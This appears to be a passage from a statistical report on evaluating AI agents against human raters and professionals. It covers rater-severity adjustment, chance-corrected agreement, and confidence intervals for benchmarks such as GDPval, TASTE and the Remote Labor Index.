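A simpler remedy is to convert each rater's scores to z-scores by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by the standard deviation of their scores. Every rater's scores then have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This works well if all the raters score the same outputs, or random samples of them. Otherwise, it treats differences in the work as differences in strictness.

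Suppose an agent's true state is 0 in spring and 0.4 in summer. Reviewer A scores all the spring recordings and the same number of summer recordings, which is half of the summer total. Reviewer B, with a severity of −0.8, scores the other half.

| Method | Spring | Summer | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracting each reviewer's own average | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
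| Reviewer effects estimated from the overlap | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Subtracting each reviewer's average recovers only three-quarters of the improvement, because Reviewer B saw the agent only at its best, which raised B's average. If Reviewer A had left when B arrived, the adjusted scores would average 0 in both seasons and show no improvement. The same would happen if the company standardised the scores within each batch.

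Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, found this problem in a yearly competition for translation software. In one of the paper's invented examples, a sentence scores 50 out of 100. Its z-score is 0 if the other sentences in its set score 25, 50 and 75, 0.39 if they score 0, 25 and 75, and −0.39 if they score 25, 75 and 100. The z-score depends on the other sentences in the set, even if the sentence's quality and the annotator's strictness stay the same.

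The effect changed real rankings. Knowles removed the human translations from the competition's data and recalculated the z-scores. The order of the remaining systems should have stayed the same, but it changed in 18 of the 25 rankings where annotators scored whole documents and often saw only some of the systems. It changed in only 4 of the 21 rankings where nearly every set of sentences included every system.

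Z-scores can still be better than doing nothing. In the translation study by Riley and colleagues, z-scores made rankings more stable, especially when the work was unevenly divided or when raters saw more of some systems than others. The study recommends them only weakly, because assigning the work well prevents much of this trouble. Knowles suggests having every annotator score one shared set first and using that set to calculate each person's average and spread. This would help a company that hires a new reviewer, if the reviewer scores the shared set the same way as later work.

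### Rasch models and training

The many-facet Rasch model, introduced earlier, also estimates severity from overlapping ratings, but without assuming equal steps between scores. It can detect raters who avoid the ends of the scale if each rater has separate thresholds between categories.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the Rasch model to ratings that 15 people had given to news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. After the adjustment, a model trained on human feedback moved from third place among the models to the top group, ahead of the summaries written by people. Differences in severity probably don't fully explain this change, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they took on, so their general strictness should already have largely cancelled out. They fitted the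 model separately to each source because a joint version didn't work, and scores from separate fits may not be on the same scale. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

Rasch models can also add raters to an existing scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked language models to rate the hatefulness of 70 social media comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. They fixed the comments' scores at the values from the human ratings, then estimated only how severe each model was and how it used the answer categories. A company could do the same with a new reviewer and well-studied recordings. The study also shows that agreement among raters doesn't prove a scale works. On a question about violence, the models reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, even though the thresholds between answers were out of order.

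Any correction for severity adds some error, because severity has to be estimated. *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* (Yeates and McCray, 2024) simulated medical exams at schools whose examiners never saw each other's students and overlapped only through a few shared videos. When the groups of examiners were equally strict on average, a Rasch adjustment barely improved the marks or made them worse. When the difference between schools was largest, the adjustment cut the error by up to 71%. So it makes sense to correct for severity when the difference is large compared with its standard error, as in the interview study, where the difference was 0.79 and the standard error 0.045.

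Calibration training is meant to reduce differences between raters before scoring begins. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Three raters separately scored five sessions with a voice agent, met to discuss their disagreements, and then each scored the same 209 sessions.

The evidence for such training is mixed, despite its popularity. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found inconsistent effects on scoring. Some studies reported modest gains, others found little change, and in some the examiners became stricter. The gains were clearest for borderline performances. In *Interrater reliability of motor severity scales for hemifacial spasm* (2023), clinicians who rated a facial movement disorder differed somewhat less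 after training, but the same pattern of strict and lenient raters remained.

Training is still worthwhile for clarifying ambiguous criteria, but it can't replace overlap. Training halfway through a series of scores can even disrupt it, since it may change the reviewers' severity, which is constant in the model. Zhang and Esposito recommend keeping at least one reviewer on every batch and giving a fraction of each batch to two reviewers. Scoring a tenth of a 300-recording batch twice would take 30 extra ratings. Both reviewers would judge the same recordings, so neither would have a harder set.

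### An overall impression that didn't follow the index

The adjusted index rose, but the reviewers' overall impression, scored from 1 to 10, did not clearly improve. Zhang and Esposito write that it drifted down on Reviewer A's scale, but their regression shows an upward trend of 0.03 standard deviations a month, no larger than its standard error. Around the release of 12 April, the index rose by 0.20 standard deviations while the impression fell by 0.43. Critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points at the same time, which might explain why the reviewers were less impressed.

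The checklist's nine groups may have left out a problem that was obvious to a person watching the interview. In June, the company was testing changes on a version of the agent that hadn't been released to candidates. The average impression of that version fell from 8.5 to 3.9, while its index barely moved, from 0.02 to −0.11. Nearly all these ratings came from one reviewer, so a change of reviewers can't explain the fall.

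Part of the reason is a ceiling effect, since most recordings earned full marks on most groups. The rise in the index came from only a few groups. The share of interviews with a fault in conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%, while interruption handling, pacing, coherence and freezes showed no clear trend. A higher index is therefore good evidence that the agent passed more checklist items, but weaker evidence that it conducted better interviews.

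### Support tickets as an outside check

Support tickets provide evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers. From 5 May to 17 September, the company counted the tickets that candidates filed about interviews and about other technical issues. The ratio of interview tickets to technical tickets fell by about 10% a month. Interview tickets did not fall in number, and if anything rose slightly, but technical tickets and interviews grew much faster. Relative to the estimated number of interviews, interview tickets fell by about 7% a month.

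Comparing the two kinds of ticket removes influences that affect both, such as growth in users or a change in how the company records complaints. But the ratio would also fall if technical problems unrelated to the agent became more common, so the decline per interview is also useful evidence. Like customer satisfaction scores, tickets come only from people who choose to respond, and the new candidates may have been more or less inclined to complain.

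The tickets support the direction of the change in the adjusted index, but not its size. Zhang and Esposito split the period at five different dates, and each time the index was higher and the ticket ratio lower after the date than before it. Any two steady trends in those directions would produce the same result, and none of the five changes in the ticket ratio was statistically significant at the 5% level.

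The tickets also don't show that evaluation caused the improvement. The company evaluated the agent throughout, so there is no comparable period or group without evaluation. Engineers might have made the same repairs after reading complaints or running their own tests. Code changes did not cluster around the dates when reviewers finished their batches, as they might have if the reviewers' findings had prompted the repairs. Of the changes, 63% fell within seven days of such a date, compared with 67% expected by chance. This doesn't rule out an effect, because the test detected the link only 37% of the time in a simulation where every change followed a finding, with delays of up to three weeks.

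To measure evaluation's effect, the company would have had to record which finding prompted each repair and deliberately vary how much evaluation it did over time. Without that, Zhang and Esposito calculate how much of the reduction in tickets evaluation would need to have caused to pay for itself. The reviewers cost $7,806 a month. In September, candidates filed about 428 fewer interview tickets than they would have at May's ratio. If each ticket costs the company $100, that reduction saved $42,800, and evaluation needed to cause 18% of it to break even. The true threshold is probably higher, since this estimate leaves out the engineers' time and the average reduction from June to September was much smaller.

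## Expert comparisons with human work: GDPval

Zara's index shows whether the agent improved, but not whether a human interviewer would have done better. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI work directly with a professional's. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations with high total wages, from lawyers to concierges, in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often some reference files, and a professional's deliverable, which took about seven hours on average to produce. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. In one, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii needs a printable guide to the club's reservation system, based on a list of steps and a set of screenshots.

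Experts in the same occupation saw the request and the files, and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every AI model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model.

The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from an AI model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Raters in the diabetes study guessed correctly 81% of the time, so this kind of blinding may be less effective than it seems.

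### Wins, ties and the 50% line

Each comparison ends in a win, a tie or a loss for the AI model. Suppose a model wins 40%, ties 10% and loses 50%. Its score depends on how the evaluator counts the ties:

| A tie counts as | AI model's score | Professionals' score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 50% |
| Half a win | 45% | 55% |
| A success | 50% | 60% |

OpenAI's headline figure counts ties as successes for the model, so a model equal to the professionals would score 50% plus half the tie rate. If 10% of comparisons were ties, for example, each side would win 45% and the model would score 55%. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the original paper, scored 47.6%, which is further from equality than it looks. If 10% of its comparisons were ties, it won 37.6% and lost 52.4%.

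Counting ties as successes makes sense for a buyer who would take equally good work at a much lower price. Giving each side half credit for a tie is better for judging which does better work, because the two scores then add up to 100% and equally good sides each score 50%.

### Scores since 2025

Later models have scored higher than 47.6%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025. On a 2026 conference poster, Patwardhan and colleagues report that the top model won or tied against industry experts roughly 74% of the time, and they describe blinded comparisons by experts as their main method. Unless ties were very common, the model won much more often than it lost. According to secondary coverage, GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, scored 83%.

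Recent results often use a different measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a launch page from July, lists Claude Fable 5 at 1,760 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,748 on GDPval-AA v2, which is run by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* describes the scores as Elo ratings (explained in the next case) from blind pairwise comparisons on the 220 public tasks. They rank AI models against each other and don't show how often a model beats professionals. The judge is almost certainly another model, since a human expert needs over an hour per comparison. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, have no GDPval row, although Artificial Analysis (2026) ran that model on GDPval tasks too.

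A win rate also depends on whether the professional used AI. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared the open model GLM 5.2 with experts who worked without AI and with experts who used it. The paper used a model as the judge and weighted occupations by their share of the economy. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted experts about half as often as it did the unaided ones. A client whose consultants already use AI should therefore expect less from an agent than its score against unaided professionals suggests.

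### What 71% agreement means

Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. For two graders of the same deliverable, with scores H₁ and H₂:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two graders' agreement is 1 if both prefer the model's work, 0.5 if one prefers it and the other calls a tie, and 0 if they pick opposite winners. Agreement averaged 70.8%.

Some of this agreement would arise by chance. Suppose two graders give verdicts at random, with 40% wins, 10% ties and 50% losses:

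- One says win and the other loss 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 40% of the time, at a distance of 1, which adds 0.40.
- One says win and the other tie 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 8% of the time, at a distance of 0.5, which adds 0.04.
- One says tie and the other loss 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10% of the time, at a distance of 0.5, which adds 0.05.

The expected distance is 0.49, so chance alone gives 51% agreement. The corrected figure is

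(0.708 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.40

The chance level depends on the assumed split of wins, ties and losses. If a weak model wins 10% of comparisons, ties 5% and loses 85%, random verdicts agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the least capable models, and their explanation is that experts can easily tell these models' work from a professional's. That may be true, but raw agreement would be higher for such models even if graders were no better at judging them. Because the 70.8% average includes weak models, the true chance level is probably above 51% and the corrected agreement below 0.40.

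The paper reports no chance-corrected coefficient. It explains that Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are "less directly applicable" because the grades are ordinal. This is a fair objection to the two kappas in their plain form, which give no credit for near misses, but not to alpha, which also works for ordered grades. With the paper's own distance, the observed disagreement is 1 − 0.708 = 0.292, and

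α = 1 − 0.292/0.49 ≈ 0.40

This is the same calculation as before, apart from alpha's small-sample correction. OpenAI therefore had all the data it needed to report alpha.

A reliability of 0.40 is low for judging a single deliverable. Averaging the ratings of three such graders would raise it to about 0.67, by the Spearman–Brown formula. The overall comparison can still be precise, as in the diabetes study.

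### Why 1,980 comparisons are worth far fewer

If the 1,980 comparisons were independent, the 95% margin around 47.6% would be

1.96 × √(0.476 × 0.524 / 1,980) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

But the nine comparisons on each task all use the same professional's deliverable, so one poor deliverable can give the model nine wins. If all nine verdicts on a task were always the same, there would be only 220 independent results, and the margin would be 6.6 points. The true margin is between 2.2 and 6.6 points, provided that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful if the same few experts wrote or graded several of an occupation's tasks.

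Zeinali and colleagues provide a rough idea of how strongly results cluster by task. Their model judge gave two separate attempts by GLM 5.2 the same verdict (success or loss) on 171 of the 220 tasks, or 78%. If half the attempts succeed, verdicts would match 50% of the time by chance, so the correlation between attempts at the same task is about 0.55. Human graders are probably noisier than the model judge, which would lower the correlation.

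With a correlation of 0.4, the formula used earlier for repeated ratings gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.4) ≈ 2.1 independent comparisons per task, or about 470 in total. That makes the margin 4.5 points, about twice what it would be if all the comparisons were independent.

The problem is much worse for single occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues publish a win rate for each, based on five tasks and 45 comparisons per model. With the same correlation, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 30 points, so a model that seems good at accounting and poor at law may be equally good at both.

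An evaluator can avoid guessing the correlation by resampling whole tasks. The evaluator draws 220 tasks at random with replacement, keeps all nine comparisons for each one drawn, calculates the win rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the win rates gives the margin of error. The paper's intervals for grader agreement come from resampling the grades within each deliverable, so they leave out uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

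### When a loss is still usable work

A loss shows only that a grader preferred the professional's work. To find out how bad the losses were, Patwardhan and colleagues took deliverables by GPT-5 that had lost and gave them to other experts:

| Second expert's verdict | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Acceptable but subpar | about 48% |
| Model's deliverable was better | about 23% |
| Bad and unfit for use | about 26% |
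| Catastrophic (harmful or dangerously wrong) | about 3% |

The paper reports the 29% total for bad and catastrophic, and the first and third rows follow by subtraction. So the work was unusable in fewer than a third of the losses.

The 23% mostly measures how much graders disagree, so it would be a mistake to add it back to the model's score. The researchers had only the losses regraded, and second graders would presumably have overturned some of the wins as well. With 40% wins and 50% losses, reversing 23% of the losses adds 11.5 points to the win rate, but reversing 23% of the wins subtracts 9.2. The 23% may even be too low, because the second experts would have learned from the wording of that option (disagreeing with the original grader) which side had won.

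The definition of failure has a large effect on estimates of the time saved. In one of the paper's scenarios, an expert has GPT-5 try a task, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the model's work falls short. The expert needs 404 minutes to do an average task and 109 to review one, and GPT-5 needs about 4.5. With the paper's success rate of 39%, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

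which is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. If the expert redoes only the 29% of losses that are bad or catastrophic, the time falls to about 185 minutes, or 2.2 times as fast. This second estimate is generous because it allows no time for improving the subpar work.

On the other hand, a win rate counts a catastrophic loss the same as a narrow one. If 3% of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, about 1.8% of all its deliverables would be. The paper's scenario saves about $54 per task, so if reviewers missed every catastrophe, the savings would be canceled out at an average cost of $3,000 per catastrophe. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out such costs.

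Some losses also had causes that were easy to fix. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting the model to check its files before submitting them removed the squares, and the win rate rose by five percentage points.

Beating a professional's deliverable doesn't guarantee usable work either, since the professional's may also be poor. The freelance projects in the next case test client acceptance directly. GDPval's prompts are also unusually complete. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length and left out details such as where to find data.

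### Model judges in place of experts

Because expert grading is slow and expensive, OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance. Correcting for the same 51% chance level gives an agreement of 0.30 for the automated grader and 0.40 for the experts, so the grader's agreement beyond chance is about a quarter lower than the experts'.

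The automated grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own answers, which is a serious drawback in a tool for comparing OpenAI's models with others. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't judge them reliably, and they still recommend human experts for grading.

The judge used by Zeinali and colleagues matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. This isn't evidence that it beats OpenAI's grader. With so few comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 84%. The test was also easier, because it treated a win and a tie as the same verdict.

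### Agreement with one person or with an average

A judge's score also depends on whether it is measured against one expert or several. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each expert finds it 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The majority verdict of three experts is right 89.6% of the time.

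| Who is judging | Agreement with one expert | Agreement with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 68% | 74% |
| A judge that is always right | 80% | 90% |

So even a perfect judge appears to be wrong a fifth of the time when it is compared with a single expert. An ordinary expert agrees with the majority 74% of the time, which would look better than human if someone compared it with the 68% agreement between two experts.

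OpenAI's comparison of 65.7% with 70.8% is fair in this respect, because both figures measure agreement with a single person. If we ignore ties and make the same assumptions as in the table, 70.8% agreement between experts means that each expert is wrong about 18% of the time, and the automated grader would be wrong about 26% of the time.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) used averages instead. It examined whether chatbots support users' control over their own decisions, for example by asking clarifying questions. In one part of the study, 468 crowdworkers scored 900 responses, about five people per response. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.583 between OpenAI's o3 model and the average human score, and 0.320 between each person and the average of the other people.

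Both figures compare scores with an average, so the comparison is mostly fair, although the average used for o3 included one more person and was therefore slightly less noisy. It shows that o3 predicted the crowd's average better than a typical crowdworker did, perhaps partly because differences in strictness lowered the crowdworkers' alphas. The result also doesn't apply to experts. Sturgeon and colleagues don't treat the crowdworkers' scores as the truth, and recommend further tests with specialists such as professional teachers.

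### TASTE: judging research proposals

Experts are hardest to replace on tasks where they barely agree with each other. In August 2026, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four researchers from a group of ten scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

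At first, a researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals, where one confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points, and they treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

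The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of these labels, against an estimated 77% for people. Both figures measure agreement with one researcher's label. The human figure is partly simulated, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. For those pairs, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the one who set the label, then checked which proposal scored higher. The two scores could come from different people, one stricter than the other, so the method probably underestimates human agreement. On the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison, agreement was 83%.

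Fable 5's task was easier in one way because it saw both proposals together. When it scored them one at a time, as in the human estimate, it reached 58%.

With 92 pairs, the 60% score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The margin is larger in practice because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. The researchers tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently at random, we would expect the best to score about 60%. Fable 5's result may be more than luck, since its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, but the test provides little evidence that any model is better than chance.

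The labels also reflect the views of only six of the ten researchers, one of whom supplied 38 of the 92. A model could lose points just for departing from that person's preferences, although other researchers seem to share many of them, judging by the 77%.

Fable 5 did worse when both proposals answered the same research question. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs that answered different questions, but only about four right out of the 18 pairs that answered the same one. The researchers told judges to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' explanations often relied on it. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

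A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, whereas GDPval's graders took over an hour per comparison. More time would probably help with the 17% of disagreements in which someone had misread a proposal. It would help less with the 44% that came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what mattered most.

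## Freelance projects judged by whether a client would accept them

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index, a test released in October 2025, judge whether a client would accept the AI's work, whereas GDPval's graders judged which deliverable was better. The test, described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, had already completed. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, games, music and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the mean time was 28.9 hours.

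An agent receives the brief and the client's files. Evaluators then compare its deliverable with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. The agent's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well, or is of significantly lower quality, so a reasonable client wouldn't accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for 2 and is also better overall than the professional's work.

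The majority verdict of three evaluators decides each project. The automation rate is the share of projects that earn a 2 or a 3.

Work that is somewhat worse than the professional's but still acceptable fits neither 1 nor 2 on this scale. In GDPval, about 48% of the second opinions on GPT-5's losing deliverables fell into that category. Mazeika and colleagues told evaluators to overlook minor flaws in the AI's work that the professional's work shared, but this doesn't solve the problem when the professional delivered more than the client needed.

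The researchers first tried detailed rubrics but found that a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. A logo can have the right name, colours and file format and still look amateurish. Holistic judgements are also quick, taking 11.4 minutes on average, because evaluators can stop at the first fatal flaw. A score of 1 alone doesn't show what went wrong, so evaluators also wrote down their reasons. In about 400 evaluations, the researchers found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems.

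Evaluators, not actual clients, judge whether an imaginary "reasonable client" would accept the work. This standard is meant to keep the evaluators' personal tastes out of the verdict, but a real client could be stricter or more lenient. Some might reject the work for a reason missing from the brief, which the researchers got from the freelancer. Others might ask for a correction and accept the second version, but the agents had only one attempt and were told not to ask questions. A client might also accept weaker work at a much lower price, since the average AI deliverable cost $2.34 to generate.

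### Six successes out of 240

No agent exceeded 2.5% in the first round. Later agents have scored far higher, but the first-round results show that a ranking can be based on very few successes.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects accepted | 95% interval | Value of accepted projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1.2%–5.3% | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | 0.9%–4.8% | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | 0.9%–4.8% | $1,280 |
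| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | 0.6%–4.2% | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | 0.4%–3.6% | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | 0.2%–3.0% | $210 |

The counts follow from the percentages. The intervals use Wilson's formula, because the familiar one (the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) works badly for small counts. For Gemini's two successes, it would give −0.3% to 2.0%, and a negative success rate is impossible. With an observed rate p, n projects and z = 1.96, Wilson's interval is

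[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For Manus, this is (0.0330 ± 0.0213)/1.016, or 1.2% to 5.3%.

All six intervals overlap, but comparing agents directly is more informative because they attempted the same projects. Only the projects that exactly one of two agents completed help show which is better. If Manus completed both of Gemini's projects and four others, the split is 4 to 0, and two equally good agents would produce a split at least that lopsided 12.5% of the time. If they had no successes in common, the split is 6 to 2, and the probability rises to 29%. Even the gap between first and last place could therefore be due to chance. The order also depends on how projects are weighted, since GPT-5's four successes were worth more than Grok 4's five.

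The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reports rates to two decimal places without confidence intervals, although an interval can be calculated from just the number of successes and the number of projects.

The intervals don't account for wrong verdicts. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had accepted, which could only lower the automation rate. Two of them also re-examined one deliverable from each of 50 random projects and found no wrongful rejections. This rules out an error rate above 5.8% with 95% confidence, because 0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. But a smaller error rate would still matter, because the top score, Manus's, is only 2.5%. If evaluators had wrongly rejected 3% of the deliverables, Manus's true rate would have been about 5.5%, and a check of 50 would still have found no mistakes 22% of the time.

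### From 2.5% to 41.3%

By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached a success rate of 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An earlier figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Fable 5 had succeeded on 35 of them, so its rate for all 240 projects could have been anywhere from 14.6%, if the other 22 had all failed, to 23.8%, if they had all succeeded.

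Part of the rise since 2025 may come from better test conditions. Each agent now had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised its work and sent it back for revision. The budget cap per project rose from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) reports a score of about 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and warns against reading 41.3% as the share of jobs that AI will remove. If the test still has 240 projects, the confidence intervals are about 35% to 48% for Fable 5.2 and 14% to 23% for Fable 5.1, so sampling error can't explain the improvement.

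### What 94.4% agreement means

Mazeika and colleagues revised the instructions and audited their evaluators until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85%. Evaluators using the final instructions agreed 94.4% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach when almost all the work is rejected. Someone who rejected all of Manus's work without opening a file would match the final verdicts 97.5% of the time.

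The paper doesn't report how many deliverables in the checked subset the evaluators accepted, so kappa has to rest on an assumption. Suppose two evaluators each accept a share q of the deliverables. By chance, they would agree

Pₑ = q² + (1 − q)²

of the time. If q is 5%, Pₑ is 0.0025 + 0.9025 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.944 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.41.

| Each evaluator accepts | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa | When one accepts, the other does too |
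|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.04 | 7% of the time |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 | 44% of the time |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 | 72% of the time |

The last column is calculated from the 5.6% of cases where the evaluators disagree. If both accept equally often, each is the only one to accept in 2.8% of cases. When q is 5%, both accept 2.2% of deliverables (5% minus 2.8%), which is 44% of those each evaluator accepts.

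For the same reason, q can't be below 2.8%, but the final acceptance rate averaged only 1.7% across the six agents. So if the 94.4% refers to pairs of evaluators choosing between accepting and rejecting, either the subset contained better work than usual, or individual evaluators accepted some deliverables that the majority vote or the later audit rejected.

Even a kappa of 0.04 wouldn't cast doubt on most of the rejections. At an acceptance rate of 3%, when one evaluator rejects a deliverable, the other does too 97% of the time. This strongly supports the paper's main finding that the agents failed almost everything. The ranking of the agents is less well supported, because it depends on the few successes, and the evaluators might hardly have agreed on which those were.

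The same 94.4% agreement would be much more impressive for an agent as good as Fable 5.2, whose acceptance rate of 41.3% would give a kappa of 0.88. But Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as deliverables become more complex, and the Center for AI Safety's mid-2026 update does not report a new agreement figure.

### Errors that a majority vote can and can't fix

Majority voting is especially useful when successes are rare, because a few wrongful acceptances can outnumber the real ones. Suppose an agent has produced 6 acceptable deliverables and 234 unacceptable ones, and each evaluator wrongly accepts an unacceptable one with probability e = 3%. A single evaluator would wrongly accept about seven, more than doubling the agent's apparent score. If the evaluators make their mistakes independently, a majority of three goes wrong with probability

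3e²(1 − e) + e³ ≈ 0.0026

which comes to 0.6 wrongful acceptances among the 234.

Majority voting improves accuracy only if each evaluator is right more than half the time. If a deliverable has an unusual strength that only 40% of evaluators would recognise, a majority of three will accept it 35% of the time, less often than a single evaluator would. The final verdict doesn't distinguish a 2 to 1 vote from a unanimous one, so the vote counts are worth publishing.

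Voting also can't fix an error that all the evaluators share. In one of the mid-2026 projects, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. If all three evaluators looked only at the picture, they would all accept the work. A tight time limit makes such mistakes more likely.

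Automated judges can share errors too. The Center for AI Safety built a judge from an AI agent and adjusted its threshold until it accepted about 3% of earlier agents' work, as people had. But the judge missed failures in newer work. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, compared with 6.25% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. Polling three copies of this judge would probably repeat the error, because it comes from the judge's limited ability to operate professional software. The judge still ranked the agents in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.90).

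### Elo ratings for work that nobody would accept

Suppose a client asks for an eight-minute video. One agent delivers eight seconds, and another delivers the full eight minutes with a robotic voice-over. The client might refuse both, so neither would raise its agent's automation rate, even though the second is much closer to the request.

To measure this kind of progress, evaluators also compared agents with each other, using the professional's work as a reference. They judged which deliverable was closer to one that a client would accept and which had higher overall quality. Only the first answer counts if at least one agent failed, and only the second counts if both succeeded. This rule prevents an attractive but incomplete deliverable from beating a plain one that a client would accept.

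The researchers then calculated Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The gap between two ratings gives the odds that one agent beats the other:

odds that A beats B = 10^((A's rating − B's rating)/400)

The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to find the ratings that best fit all the comparisons together, and set the professionals' rating at 1,000. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 that the higher-rated side wins a comparison. If one video agent wins 75% of its comparisons with another, its odds are 3 to 1, and the gap is 400 × log₁₀ 3 ≈ 191 points. The gap would be the same even if a client would reject everything that either agent makes.

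Manus had an Elo score of 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411. The 98-point gap means that Manus should win about 64% of their comparisons, which is more informative than knowing that Manus completed six projects and Gemini two. Elo can also show that an apparent difference is probably noise. GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through a command line and two when it operated a computer's graphical interface, but its Elo scores were 436 and 431, so each setup should win about half of the comparisons between them.

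The gap between an agent's score and the professionals' score of 1,000 is less reliable. Manus's gap of 491 points implies that it would beat a professional 5.6% of the time, yet evaluators judged its work at least as good as the professional's in only 2.5% of projects. The ratings are therefore better for comparing agents than for estimating how often a client would accept their work.

Evaluators could choose either agent or call them equal, and they gave the same answer in 56.9% of these comparisons. If the three answers were equally common, chance agreement would be 33.3%, and agreement corrected for chance would be (0.569 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.35. Evaluators chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases, which Mazeika and colleagues take as a sign that they nearly always agree on the direction of the difference.

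The strength of that evidence depends on how often evaluators answered "equal", which the paper doesn't report. In the remaining 37.2% of cases, one evaluator picked a winner and the other answered "equal". If a third of all answers were "equal", two evaluators who both picked a winner would have picked the same one 88% of the time. If 60% were "equal", that would fall to 72%, and opposite winners would be rare mainly because most answers were "equal".

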